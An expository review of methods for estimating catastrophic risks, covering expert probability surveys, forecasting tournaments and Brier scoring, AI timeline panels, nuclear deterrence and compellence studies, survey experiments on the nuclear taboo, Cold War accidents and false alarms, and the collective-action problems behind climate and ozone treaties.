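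Scholars who have compared the methods tend to recommend using several. Scouras, in *Reflections*, concluded that case studies, expert judgment, probabilistic risk assessment and complex systems theory each added something unique to the study of nuclear war, but that none was sufficient alone. *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) includes a survey of methods for quantifying existential hazards that reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that researchers be more open about how they apply these methods. Combining methods helps most when they fail in different ways. Survey experiments and wargames both rely on pretend stakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and archival records.

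### Asking experts for probabilities

When other methods can't produce an estimate, researchers ask experts to judge the probability of a catastrophe. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The most common range was 1 to 9 percent, which only 18 of them chose, and a second cluster fell between 50 and 59 percent. Scouras suspected that intuition on this question is coarse and tends towards either 1 or 50 percent. Lugar's office did not ask for reasons, so nobody can tell whether the specialists knew different facts, understood the question differently or were guessing.

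Scouras also examined the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947. The clock has no defined scale, so ten minutes to midnight need not mean half the danger of five. It also moves too rarely to register a short crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came while the clock showed danger declining, and the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 came during the period when it showed the least danger.

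Some nuclear specialists prefer not to give numerical probabilities. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) respond with the example of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the plan had a 30 percent chance of success, but told Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean probabilities ranging from 20 to 80 percent. Giving a number at least makes such disagreements visible, although Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it can also make a guess look like a measurement.

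### Scoring forecasts

Another advantage of numerical probabilities is that people can check them. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent of them happen.

Suppose that three out of ten border disputes lead to fighting. Anna gave each of the ten a 30 percent chance, so her calibration is perfect, although she has no idea which disputes are dangerous. Ben gave 80 percent to the three that led to fighting and 10 percent to the other seven. The Brier score rewards him for telling them apart. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better:

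Anna: (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21

Ben: (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.019

Someone who always answered 50 percent would score 0.25.

The Good Judgment Project used such scores to find out who forecasts well and why. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament on elections, conflicts and economies, with most questions answered within months. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams and recruited thousands of volunteers. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probability or none, and to work in groups or alone. Each year they put the top 2 percent, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, selecting the best forecasters, training, teamwork and weighting better forecasters more heavily all beat the plain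 average of the crowd. Williams and colleagues note that superforecasters also outperformed experts and intelligence analysts.

These forecasters were good at questions with quick answers, but Brier scores are a poor way to tell who is good at forecasting rare catastrophes. Suppose the true chance of a disaster in any given year is 1 percent, and Anna says 1 percent while Ben says 0.1 percent. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and Ben gets the better score although he underestimated the danger tenfold. Anna would win over a very long run, but only by an average of 0.000081 points a year, and no tournament lasts long enough to detect that difference.

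In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described ordinary forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to extreme risks, because feedback is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. One of their remedies was reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question that won't be settled in their lifetime. But if both groups share a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for repeating it.

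### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 to bring experts' and superforecasters' views of the largest risks closer together. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and about half were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biology. They forecast alone at first, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Clancy took his estimates of extinction risk from this tournament.

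The experts were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The median expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The gap was narrower for nuclear weapons, with experts giving an 8 percent chance that they would kill a tenth of the population by 2100 and superforecasters giving 4 percent. However, only 12 nuclear experts answered, compared with 88 superforecasters.

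Four months of discussion barely reduced the participants' disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found this puzzling if the participants were careful reasoners who weighed each new piece of evidence. Such people should have moved towards one another as they shared what they knew. The result is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they will not be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for decades. Karger and colleagues noted that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

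The explanation is plausible, but there is also an innocent explanation for the pattern. Someone who believes the danger comes from AI systems nobody has built yet should give ordinary answers about the next few years and alarming ones about 2100. The overestimates of other people's views are harder to explain this way, but they could arise simply because worried people talk mostly to one another. Many participants may also have heard the main arguments before they arrived, which would have left little for four months of discussion to add.

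### How the forecasts have turned out

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Participants had underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

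| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 3.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 4.50 dollars. The actual cost was 7.50 dollars. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only where progress was fast. Their better results on AI are therefore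 not clear evidence of deeper insight. The results on the four AI questions may also all reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress, in which case they amount to one piece of evidence rather than four.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed no change, or another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate than the typical participant, but still no more accurate than the trend rule.

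The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their worry about catastrophe were all close to zero, so the organisers could not use accuracy, as they had hoped, to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. The next large group of questions can be scored in 2030. One of them asks whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent.

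The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies about imminent superintelligence. They also found that about half of the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A decision-maker who consults only one expert therefore misses about half of the overall uncertainty.

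The median expert on the panel gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard problems in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later round, in which the institute asked how AI will affect the development of AI itself, because some experts believe that this could lead to an explosion of capabilities. The round in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covered the arrival of AGI and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It was the first to repeat a question from the summer of 2025, which lets the institute see whether the panel's views are changing.

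The panel may be too cautious, since the tournament's participants in 2022 underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. But a system can do very well on a test and still fall short in many occupations, so those errors don't show how far off a forecast about AGI would be.

Surveys of AI researchers can give very different dates for the same milestone from one year to the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted under human direction, discusses a large survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Businesses take time to adopt a technology, but 69 years is a long time to adopt machines that would be better at everything. The wording of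 a question alone can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues concluded that nobody's calibration can be checked yet, because the field has no resolved AGI forecasts. They advised governments to use forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for.

AI systems now make forecasts too. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and reports that human professionals beat the AI entrants each time, though in one quarter the margin could have been due to chance. Several papers have claimed that AI matches superforecasters, but they tested it on already settled questions, whose answers can leak into the system's data. Better machine forecasts would make it easier to ask thousands of questions, but they would not create a record of catastrophes to learn from.

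### Putting numbers on nuclear war

Williams and colleagues ran the largest survey of expert opinion on nuclear risk. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The median expert said 5 percent, the median superforecaster 1 percent and a sample of the American public 10 percent.

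They also converted some earlier forecasts into yearly rates. The table adds rates for their own survey, calculated by spreading each probability evenly over 20 years.

| Who answered | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 nuclear experts, 2022 | Loss of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
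| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Loss of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.26% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

Much of the spread in these estimates arises because they answer different questions, and a single nuclear explosion is far more likely than the loss of a tenth of humanity. But experts and superforecasters still differ by a factor of two to five on the same question. All the annual rates are below 3.6 percent, so 81 years without nuclear use is too short a record to refute any of them.

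The two groups' estimates of the risk differed fivefold, but they agreed more closely about what would reduce it. Williams and colleagues asked about six policies, including a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and reviews in which each state looks for ways its weapons could go off by accident or mistake. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk by 25 percent and the reviews by 20 percent, while the superforecasters said 15 and 10 percent. The experts expected all six policies together to cut the risk by 50 percent, and the superforecasters expected 42 percent. The two groups also seem to agree on which policy to try first. Nobody has tested these judgments either, and most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe.

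They gave similar answers about what would increase the risk. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. The median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it, and put the chance of an invasion by 2030 at 25 percent. Unlike a single overall estimate, conditional forecasts like these bear directly on choices.

A National Academies committee that included Scouras had recently reached much the same view. Congress had ordered a study of how to analyse the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and the committee published its first conclusions in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). It found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and it described expert judgment as often the only information available. The committee did not estimate the risk itself, and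 it thought the uncertainties were so large that the policy relevance of an overall risk figure was unclear.

The committee still thought that risk analysis works well on narrower questions, such as how reliable a stockpile is or which nuclear facilities inspectors should visit most often. It also concluded that relative risks may be more useful to a decision-maker than absolute ones, and easier to explain. A government choosing between two safeguards needs to know which one lowers the risk more. But to decide how much to spend on nuclear safety compared with, say, pandemics, it needs to know the absolute risk, and the wide disagreement among forecasters is still a serious obstacle to that.

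*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second report from the National Academies committee, examined what the US government does in practice and found few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. The main one was a qualitative tool at US Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. Analysts there update an assessment of each nuclear-armed adversary every day, and the commander sends a summary to the secretary of defense every week. The tool covers the danger that an adversary will decide to attack. Its official scope excludes accidental and inadvertent launches, although Scouras thinks accidents, misunderstandings and false alarms were arguably the more likely route to nuclear use during the Cold War.

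## What makes the use of nuclear weapons more or less likely?

Researchers disagree about whether leaders have held back from nuclear attacks since 1945 because they feared retaliation or because they thought such attacks were wrong. Other researchers study the organisations that handle the weapons, and how often an accident or false alarm could have started a war that no leader wanted.

### Deterrence and the role of chance

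Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from acting by threatening harm in response. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) distinguishes simple deterrence, in which a state threatens to answer a nuclear attack on itself, from extended deterrence, in which it threatens to use nuclear weapons to protect an ally. Few people doubt that a country would strike back at an enemy trying to destroy it. Threats made on an ally's behalf are harder to believe, because an American president who defended Berlin might lose Boston to a retaliatory strike.

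How well a nuclear threat deters depends on how much damage the attack would do and how likely the state is to carry it out. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) criticize recent research for treating these as one thing. McGeorge Bundy thought the damage would be so great that the mere existence of the weapons deterred. Others thought a state also had to convince its opponents that it would use them. The two views lead to different predictions about small, accurate nuclear weapons. A threat to use them is easier to believe, which should strengthen deterrence, but they would do less damage, so leaders might be less afraid of starting a nuclear exchange.

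Thomas Schelling asked how a state could credibly threaten a war that would destroy it too. His answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". The state puts forces on alert or moves troops close to the enemy's, creating a risk of a war that neither side wants, rather than threatening to start a nuclear war on purpose. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together near a cliff edge. Either can frighten the other by stepping closer to the edge, even though neither would believe a threat to jump.

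A simple calculation shows how much risk a state should accept. Suppose backing down is worth 0, winning is worth V and nuclear war costs C. If the state stands firm, it faces a probability p of war and otherwise wins, so it gains on average

(1 − p)V − pC,

which is positive as long as p is below V/(V + C). If war would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good, the state should accept a risk of up to 1 percent. As the crisis goes on and the risk rises, the side with the lower limit should back down first. But neither side knows the other's limit, and both can be wrong about how large the risk already is.

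Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) studied nuclear threats that rely on automation, a newer way to leave something to chance. A leader who hands a launch decision to a machine gives up the ability to back out. This could make the threat easier to believe, but it would also make a mistaken launch harder to stop.

Deterrence is hard to test because success leaves no event to study. In the introduction to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum 21* (2019), the historian Francis Gavin adds that it works through fear and resolve, which researchers can hardly observe. Russia's war in Ukraine shows the difficulty. *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) cites a 257-page German index of Russian nuclear statements and foreign responses up to June 2023. Western governments sent weapons to Ukraine despite Russia's threats, but nobody knows what they would have sent, or how soon, if Russia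 had made none.

### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

Compellence is easier to observe than deterrence. A compellent threat is meant to make an opponent change its behavior, for example by withdrawing troops, so researchers can check whether the opponent complied. In 2013, two statistical studies in the same issue of *International Organization* seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that the state with the larger arsenal would lose less in a nuclear war and could therefore run more risk. In the calculation above, reducing the loss from war from 99 to 49 raises the acceptable risk from 1 to 2 percent. He studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, divided into 52 observations of one state facing another, and found that the superior state was more likely to win. In a later version, *The Correlates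 of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimated that superior states were more than ten times as likely as inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) covers more than 200 compellent threats made from 1918 to 2001 by states with and without nuclear weapons. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than the others. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their later book, nuclear-armed states succeeded only 10 times, which is about 20 percent of the 50 threats by such states in the dataset. Sechser and Fuhrmann reasoned that opponents doubt these threats because a state cannot seize territory with nuclear weapons and would face severe consequences for using them.

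Sechser and Fuhrmann then criticized Kroenig's statistics in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*. In his 20 crises, states with nuclear superiority had won about as often as their opponents. Kroenig had entered each pair of states twice, so the Cuban missile crisis appeared once as an American victory and once as a Soviet defeat. This double counting makes the margin of error look about 30 percent smaller than it is, unless the analyst corrects for it. Kroenig did correct for it, but they found errors in his correction. They acknowledged that his main result still held after they fixed the errors, though it was weaker.

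Sechser and Fuhrmann's point about alliances weakened Kroenig's finding more. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union prevailed although the United States had the larger arsenal, which seems to contradict his finding. But Kroenig also paired the Soviet Union with Britain and with France, as if the American arsenal did not protect them, and this gave him four observations in which the side with the larger arsenal won. When Sechser and Fuhrmann accounted for alliances, the effect of nuclear superiority disappeared.

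Kroenig objected in turn that almost nothing predicted success in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data except a show of force during the crisis. Some of their results suggested that weak states do better at making threats, which he thought meant the data were badly coded. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that his study had also found that conventional strength predicted success poorly, and that weak states often have good reasons to resist strong ones.

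The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Kroenig tested whether states with larger arsenals than their opponents did better in crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly tested whether targets gave in more often to demands from states with nuclear weapons than to demands from states without them. Neither study isolated cases in which a state actually made a nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, searched for such cases and found only ten since 1945.

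| Date | Who threatened whom | Demand | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | US, Japan | Surrender | Yes |
| 1956 | USSR, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | No |
| 1958 | USSR, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | USSR, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | US, USSR | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
| June 1969 | USSR, China | Return to border talks | No |
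| August 1969 | USSR, China | Return to border talks | Yes |
| October 1969 | US, USSR and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
| 1973 | US, Egypt | Drop request for US and Soviet troops | No |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorists | No |

Several of these entries are debatable. Britain and France left Suez, for example, but Downes and Glaser thought the Soviet threat was very probably not the reason. In October 1969 President Nixon ordered a nuclear alert that the Soviets would notice but the American public would not. The alert was so limited that it looked like a bluff, and Moscow could not tell what he wanted. In the Cuban case Kennedy also made concessions, promising not to invade the island and secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. Ten cases are also too few to show much. With three successes in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for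 the true success rate runs from 7 to 65 percent.

Downes and Glaser also explain why the size of an arsenal may not predict the outcome of a nuclear crisis even if it matters. A government that knows it is weaker, or cares less about the dispute, will usually give way before the dispute becomes a crisis. The governments that do enter a crisis are therefore about equally strong and determined, and the result depends on what they learn about each other during it. The nuclear balance should matter more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan in 1945, because the target had no chance to take the balance into account earlier.

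Preble and Ruiz distrust the statistics altogether. They argue that each crisis depended on particular people and misjudgments, and that the leaders did not see superiority as leverage. Documents from a crisis are better evidence of what leaders were thinking than a count of warheads. But if every crisis is unique, their four cases support a general rule against superiority no better than Kroenig's 20 support one in its favour.

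Even if a larger arsenal brings some bargaining power, trying to get one can make war more likely. In the earlier first-strike example, moving missiles onto submarines raised the threshold at which striking first looked better. Weapons that can destroy more of the enemy's missiles lower it again. The enemy can see this, and may respond by building more missiles or planning to launch them sooner.

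This matters more now that no treaty limits American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. New START, the last such treaty, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and expired in February 2026. In 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress had already called for the United States to enlarge its nuclear force, change its composition, or both, to deal with Russia and China together. In April 2026 Preble and Ruiz wrote that they saw no meaningful American effort at arms control. They argued that a state needs only enough weapons to retaliate after any attack. If Washington and Moscow both act on Kroenig's view instead, neither is likely to stay ahead for long, and each will have less reliable information about what the other is building.

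### Is there a taboo against using nuclear weapons?

Fear of retaliation doesn't easily explain why states with nuclear weapons have not used them since 1945 against countries that have none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that leaders came to see nuclear use as illegitimate, a taboo rather than an option to weigh. In the Korean War, many officials in the Eisenhower administration believed that atomic weapons could stop China's counteroffensive. Tannenwald attributes Eisenhower's restraint largely to concern about public reaction at home and abroad.

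The case is suggestive, but it has several possible explanations. China had a nuclear-armed ally in the Soviet Union, and a president may fear public anger without sharing the moral view behind it. The Eisenhower administration also seriously considered using the weapons, which suggests that their use was not unthinkable then, although the taboo may have grown stronger later. The evidence from the 1991 Gulf War is also ambiguous. Colin Powell, then the senior American officer, wrote in his memoirs that he had his staff study a nuclear attack on Iraqi troops in the desert. They found that it would take a considerable number of weapons to seriously damage a single division, and he had the analysis destroyed. His reaction suggests that he found the idea embarrassing, but the findings were also a military reason to reject it.

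Survey experiments can separate these motives, at least among the public. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) asked a sample of Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory that was building nuclear weapons. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed. If the aversion were a moral taboo, a difference in effectiveness should not change so many people's preferences. *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a blog post about the study, points out that most of those who still preferred conventional weapons were worried about setting a precedent, not about morality.

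In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave 780 American adults a choice like the one President Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, Iran had attacked a US ship and started a war, and 20,000 American soldiers would die capturing Tehran. The president could instead bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 67 percent preferred a conventional attack killing 100,000 civilians to the invasion, 55.6 percent preferred a nuclear attack killing the same number, and 47.7 percent preferred a nuclear attack killing 2 million.

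About 60 percent of respondents said they would approve if the president carried out the nuclear attack that killed 2 million people. Some who would have chosen the invasion would therefore have supported a president who chose the bomb, which weakens the case for relying on public opinion to restrain a leader. But according to The Journalist's Resource (2017), when another group could choose a diplomatic settlement that left Iran's supreme leader in place without political power, about as many chose it as had chosen the smaller nuclear attack. Part of the support for bombing therefore comes from giving respondents only two ways to end the war.

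A larger experiment suggests that the 2017 percentages depend heavily on the details of the scenario. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), 2,957 Americans read a version of the same scenario in which the projected losses of American troops varied. The share who preferred a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians rose from about 14 percent when the text gave no figure for those losses to 50 percent when it projected 40,000 dead soldiers. For a strike that killed 2 million, the share rose from 15 to only 36 percent, well below the 47.7 percent of 2017, although twice as many soldiers were at risk. Attitudes may have changed, but the comparison is loose because the participants came from a paid online panel and the researchers had asked for equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

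The researchers then offered everyone both strikes. Among people who had first seen only the strike that killed 2 million, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. Nearly all of those supporters chose the smaller strike, which one respondent called "kind of like a bargain". Support barely changed among people who had first seen the smaller strike and were then offered the larger one as well. Support therefore rose only when people were offered a less terrible option than one they had already rejected. An adviser who gives a president the option of a limited strike, hoping to encourage restraint, could instead make nuclear use more likely.

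Sagan and Valentino, with Janina Dill, later ran similar experiments in Britain, France and Israel. Goddard and Larkin report that the results were much the same as in the United States. People preferred conventional weapons when all else was equal, accepted nuclear ones when these worked better, and became less willing as civilian deaths rose. Some researchers dispute that norms are weak. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated one of the American experiments with questions about ethics and international law, and found that rules against attacking civilians significantly reduced support. In other experiments, support fell when respondents read about the disadvantages of nuclear use.

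Such answers are poor predictors of what a leader would do. Respondents are told that the bomb will end the war sooner and how many soldiers it will save, which no adviser could honestly promise a president. They also decide without hearing from generals, allies or experts, many of whom would object loudly, as Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out. Reid Pauly's study of Cold War wargames gives some evidence about officials and other elites. The players worried about retaliation and about being seen as warmongers.

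The surveys do bear on one part of Tannenwald's argument. If leaders held back partly because they expected public revulsion at home, that restraint may be fragile, because a president who was losing a war could find that much of the public would accept a nuclear strike. Whether he would still refuse depends on his own beliefs and the people around him, and there is much less evidence about those.

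### Accidents and false alarms

Nuclear weapons could also be used without anyone deliberately starting a war. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One bomb went through several of its arming steps, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The greater danger is that officers mistake an accident or a faulty warning for an attack and respond.

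Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is the best-known study of how American nuclear forces handled these dangers. Sagan worked out what two rival theories predicted. High-reliability theory implied that an organisation would have few serious close calls if it had leaders who put safety first, disciplined crews, plenty of backup systems and a habit of learning from mistakes. Perrow's normal accident theory implied that close calls would turn up in the records even of an organisation with a good reputation, that some of the backup systems would cause trouble, and that people would conceal errors.

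Scott Sagan chose nuclear forces as a hard test of Charles Perrow's normal accident theory because they had large budgets and strict discipline, and no accidental war had ever happened. He then searched military records and interviewed officers, paying particular attention to October 1962, when the United States put its forces on their highest alert of the Cold War.

The records contained many dangerous incidents that senior leaders had not known about. On the night of 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

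The next day, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a long-range missile on a scheduled test, although the Air Force had put nuclear warheads on other missiles there because of the crisis. A Soviet observer could have taken the launch for the start of an attack. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, crews hurried the first Minuteman missiles into service and bypassed some of the safeguards against unauthorised launch. On 28 October, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida near Tampa, and commanders learned that the warning was false when nothing exploded. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two.

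Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained this record better. Several incidents involved safety or warning equipment, as Perrow would expect. The organisations also learned less than the high-reliability researchers would predict, because officers had careers and reputations to protect and official reports left out or played down embarrassing errors. In November 1979, 17 years after the false alarm in New Jersey, test data again reached live warning screens at the American air defence headquarters and appeared as a large Soviet attack. A faulty computer chip caused more false warnings the following June.

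The evidence doesn't completely settle the matter, because somebody or something stopped the chain of events in every case, and a high-reliability researcher can count the officer at Volk Field as a safeguard that worked. Sagan replies that nobody had planned that safeguard. The records show that the system produced more dangerous faults than its leaders believed, but not how close any fault came to causing a war. The Soviet Union had similar problems. In September 1983 its new satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false.

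Adding a second warning system helps less than it seems to. Suppose each of two systems gives a false alarm on one day in 100. If their faults are independent, both will give one on the same day only once in 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years. If the same software error or misread satellite data can affect both, they may give false alarms together nearly as often as one does alone, and officers will trust the false warning more because both systems gave it.

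Sagan's findings also reveal a problem with Schelling's theory. Kennedy's government raised the alert partly to show Moscow that it was serious, and the alert created much of the danger at Volk Field, Vandenberg and Malmstrom. But a risk can put pressure on an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. The Soviets could see that American bombers were in the air, but they did not know about the miswired alarm in Wisconsin. Kennedy did not know about it either, so he could not account for it when he decided how much risk to run.

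## Why do countries fail to prevent environmental damage they can foresee?

In 1992, more than 150 governments signed a treaty that aimed to prevent dangerous warming, but emissions kept rising. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*, a news article about a yearly review of climate research, puts carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement in 2025 at a record 38.1 billion tonnes. Countries' latest pledges would lower global emissions by 12 percent between 2019 and 2035, but limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 55 percent.

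Economists usually explain this failure as a collective action problem. Every country would gain if all of them paid to prevent the damage, but each gains more by leaving the cost to the others. Suppose that cutting a tonne of emissions costs 30 dollars and prevents 100 dollars of damage, spread equally over 20 countries. A country that cuts a tonne alone pays 30 dollars and avoids 5 dollars of damage to itself. If all 20 cut a tonne, each pays 30 dollars and avoids 100. But a country that stays out while the other 19 cut avoids 95 dollars of damage and pays nothing. Each country is therefore tempted to stay out, whatever the others do.

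### How communities solve the problem

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it unless the state takes control or divides the land into private plots. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined real pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found that many communities had managed them for generations without either remedy.

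One of Elinor Ostrom's examples was the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where boats had fought over the best spots. The fishers listed the usable sites and everyone entitled to fish, and each September they drew lots for starting positions. Each day until January, every boat moved one site east, and after that one site west, so everybody got a turn at the good sites. Enforcement took almost no effort, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good site would be there to notice an intruder.

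Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lived arrangements for managing a shared resource tended to meet. It is clear where the resource begins and ends and who may use it, the rules fit local circumstances, and the users can change them. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, and there is an easy way to settle disputes. The government lets users make their own rules, and larger systems are made up of layers of smaller ones. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found the conditions well supported. But the evidence is mostly observational, and people who already trust one another may find it easier both to write good rules and to look after the resource.

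The atmosphere meets few of these conditions. No country can keep another from using it, and no authority above governments can punish a country that emits too much. Monitoring is a smaller obstacle, because countries keep records of the fuel they burn. Ostrom later argued that cities, provinces and firms should act without waiting for a world treaty, since many cuts also bring local benefits such as cleaner air. In the example above, a country would gain by acting alone only if those benefits were worth more than 25 dollars a tonne.

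### Why the ozone treaty held

Countries have solved one global problem of this kind. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and the world has almost stopped using the main ones. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target.

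The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty has to make membership worthwhile, because nobody can force a government to join or stay. The Montreal Protocol did this partly by restricting trade between members and non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them. Suppose joining costs a country $3 million, while staying out costs it $1 million in lost trade for every tenth of the world market that has joined. Staying out is cheaper until three tenths of the market has joined. Beyond that point, joining is cheaper, and each new member further raises the cost of staying out.

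The negotiators also ensured that early members would not pay alone. The treaty took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries together accounting for two thirds of world consumption, which is well past the tipping point in the example. From 1990, rich members paid poor ones for the extra cost of switching to other chemicals.

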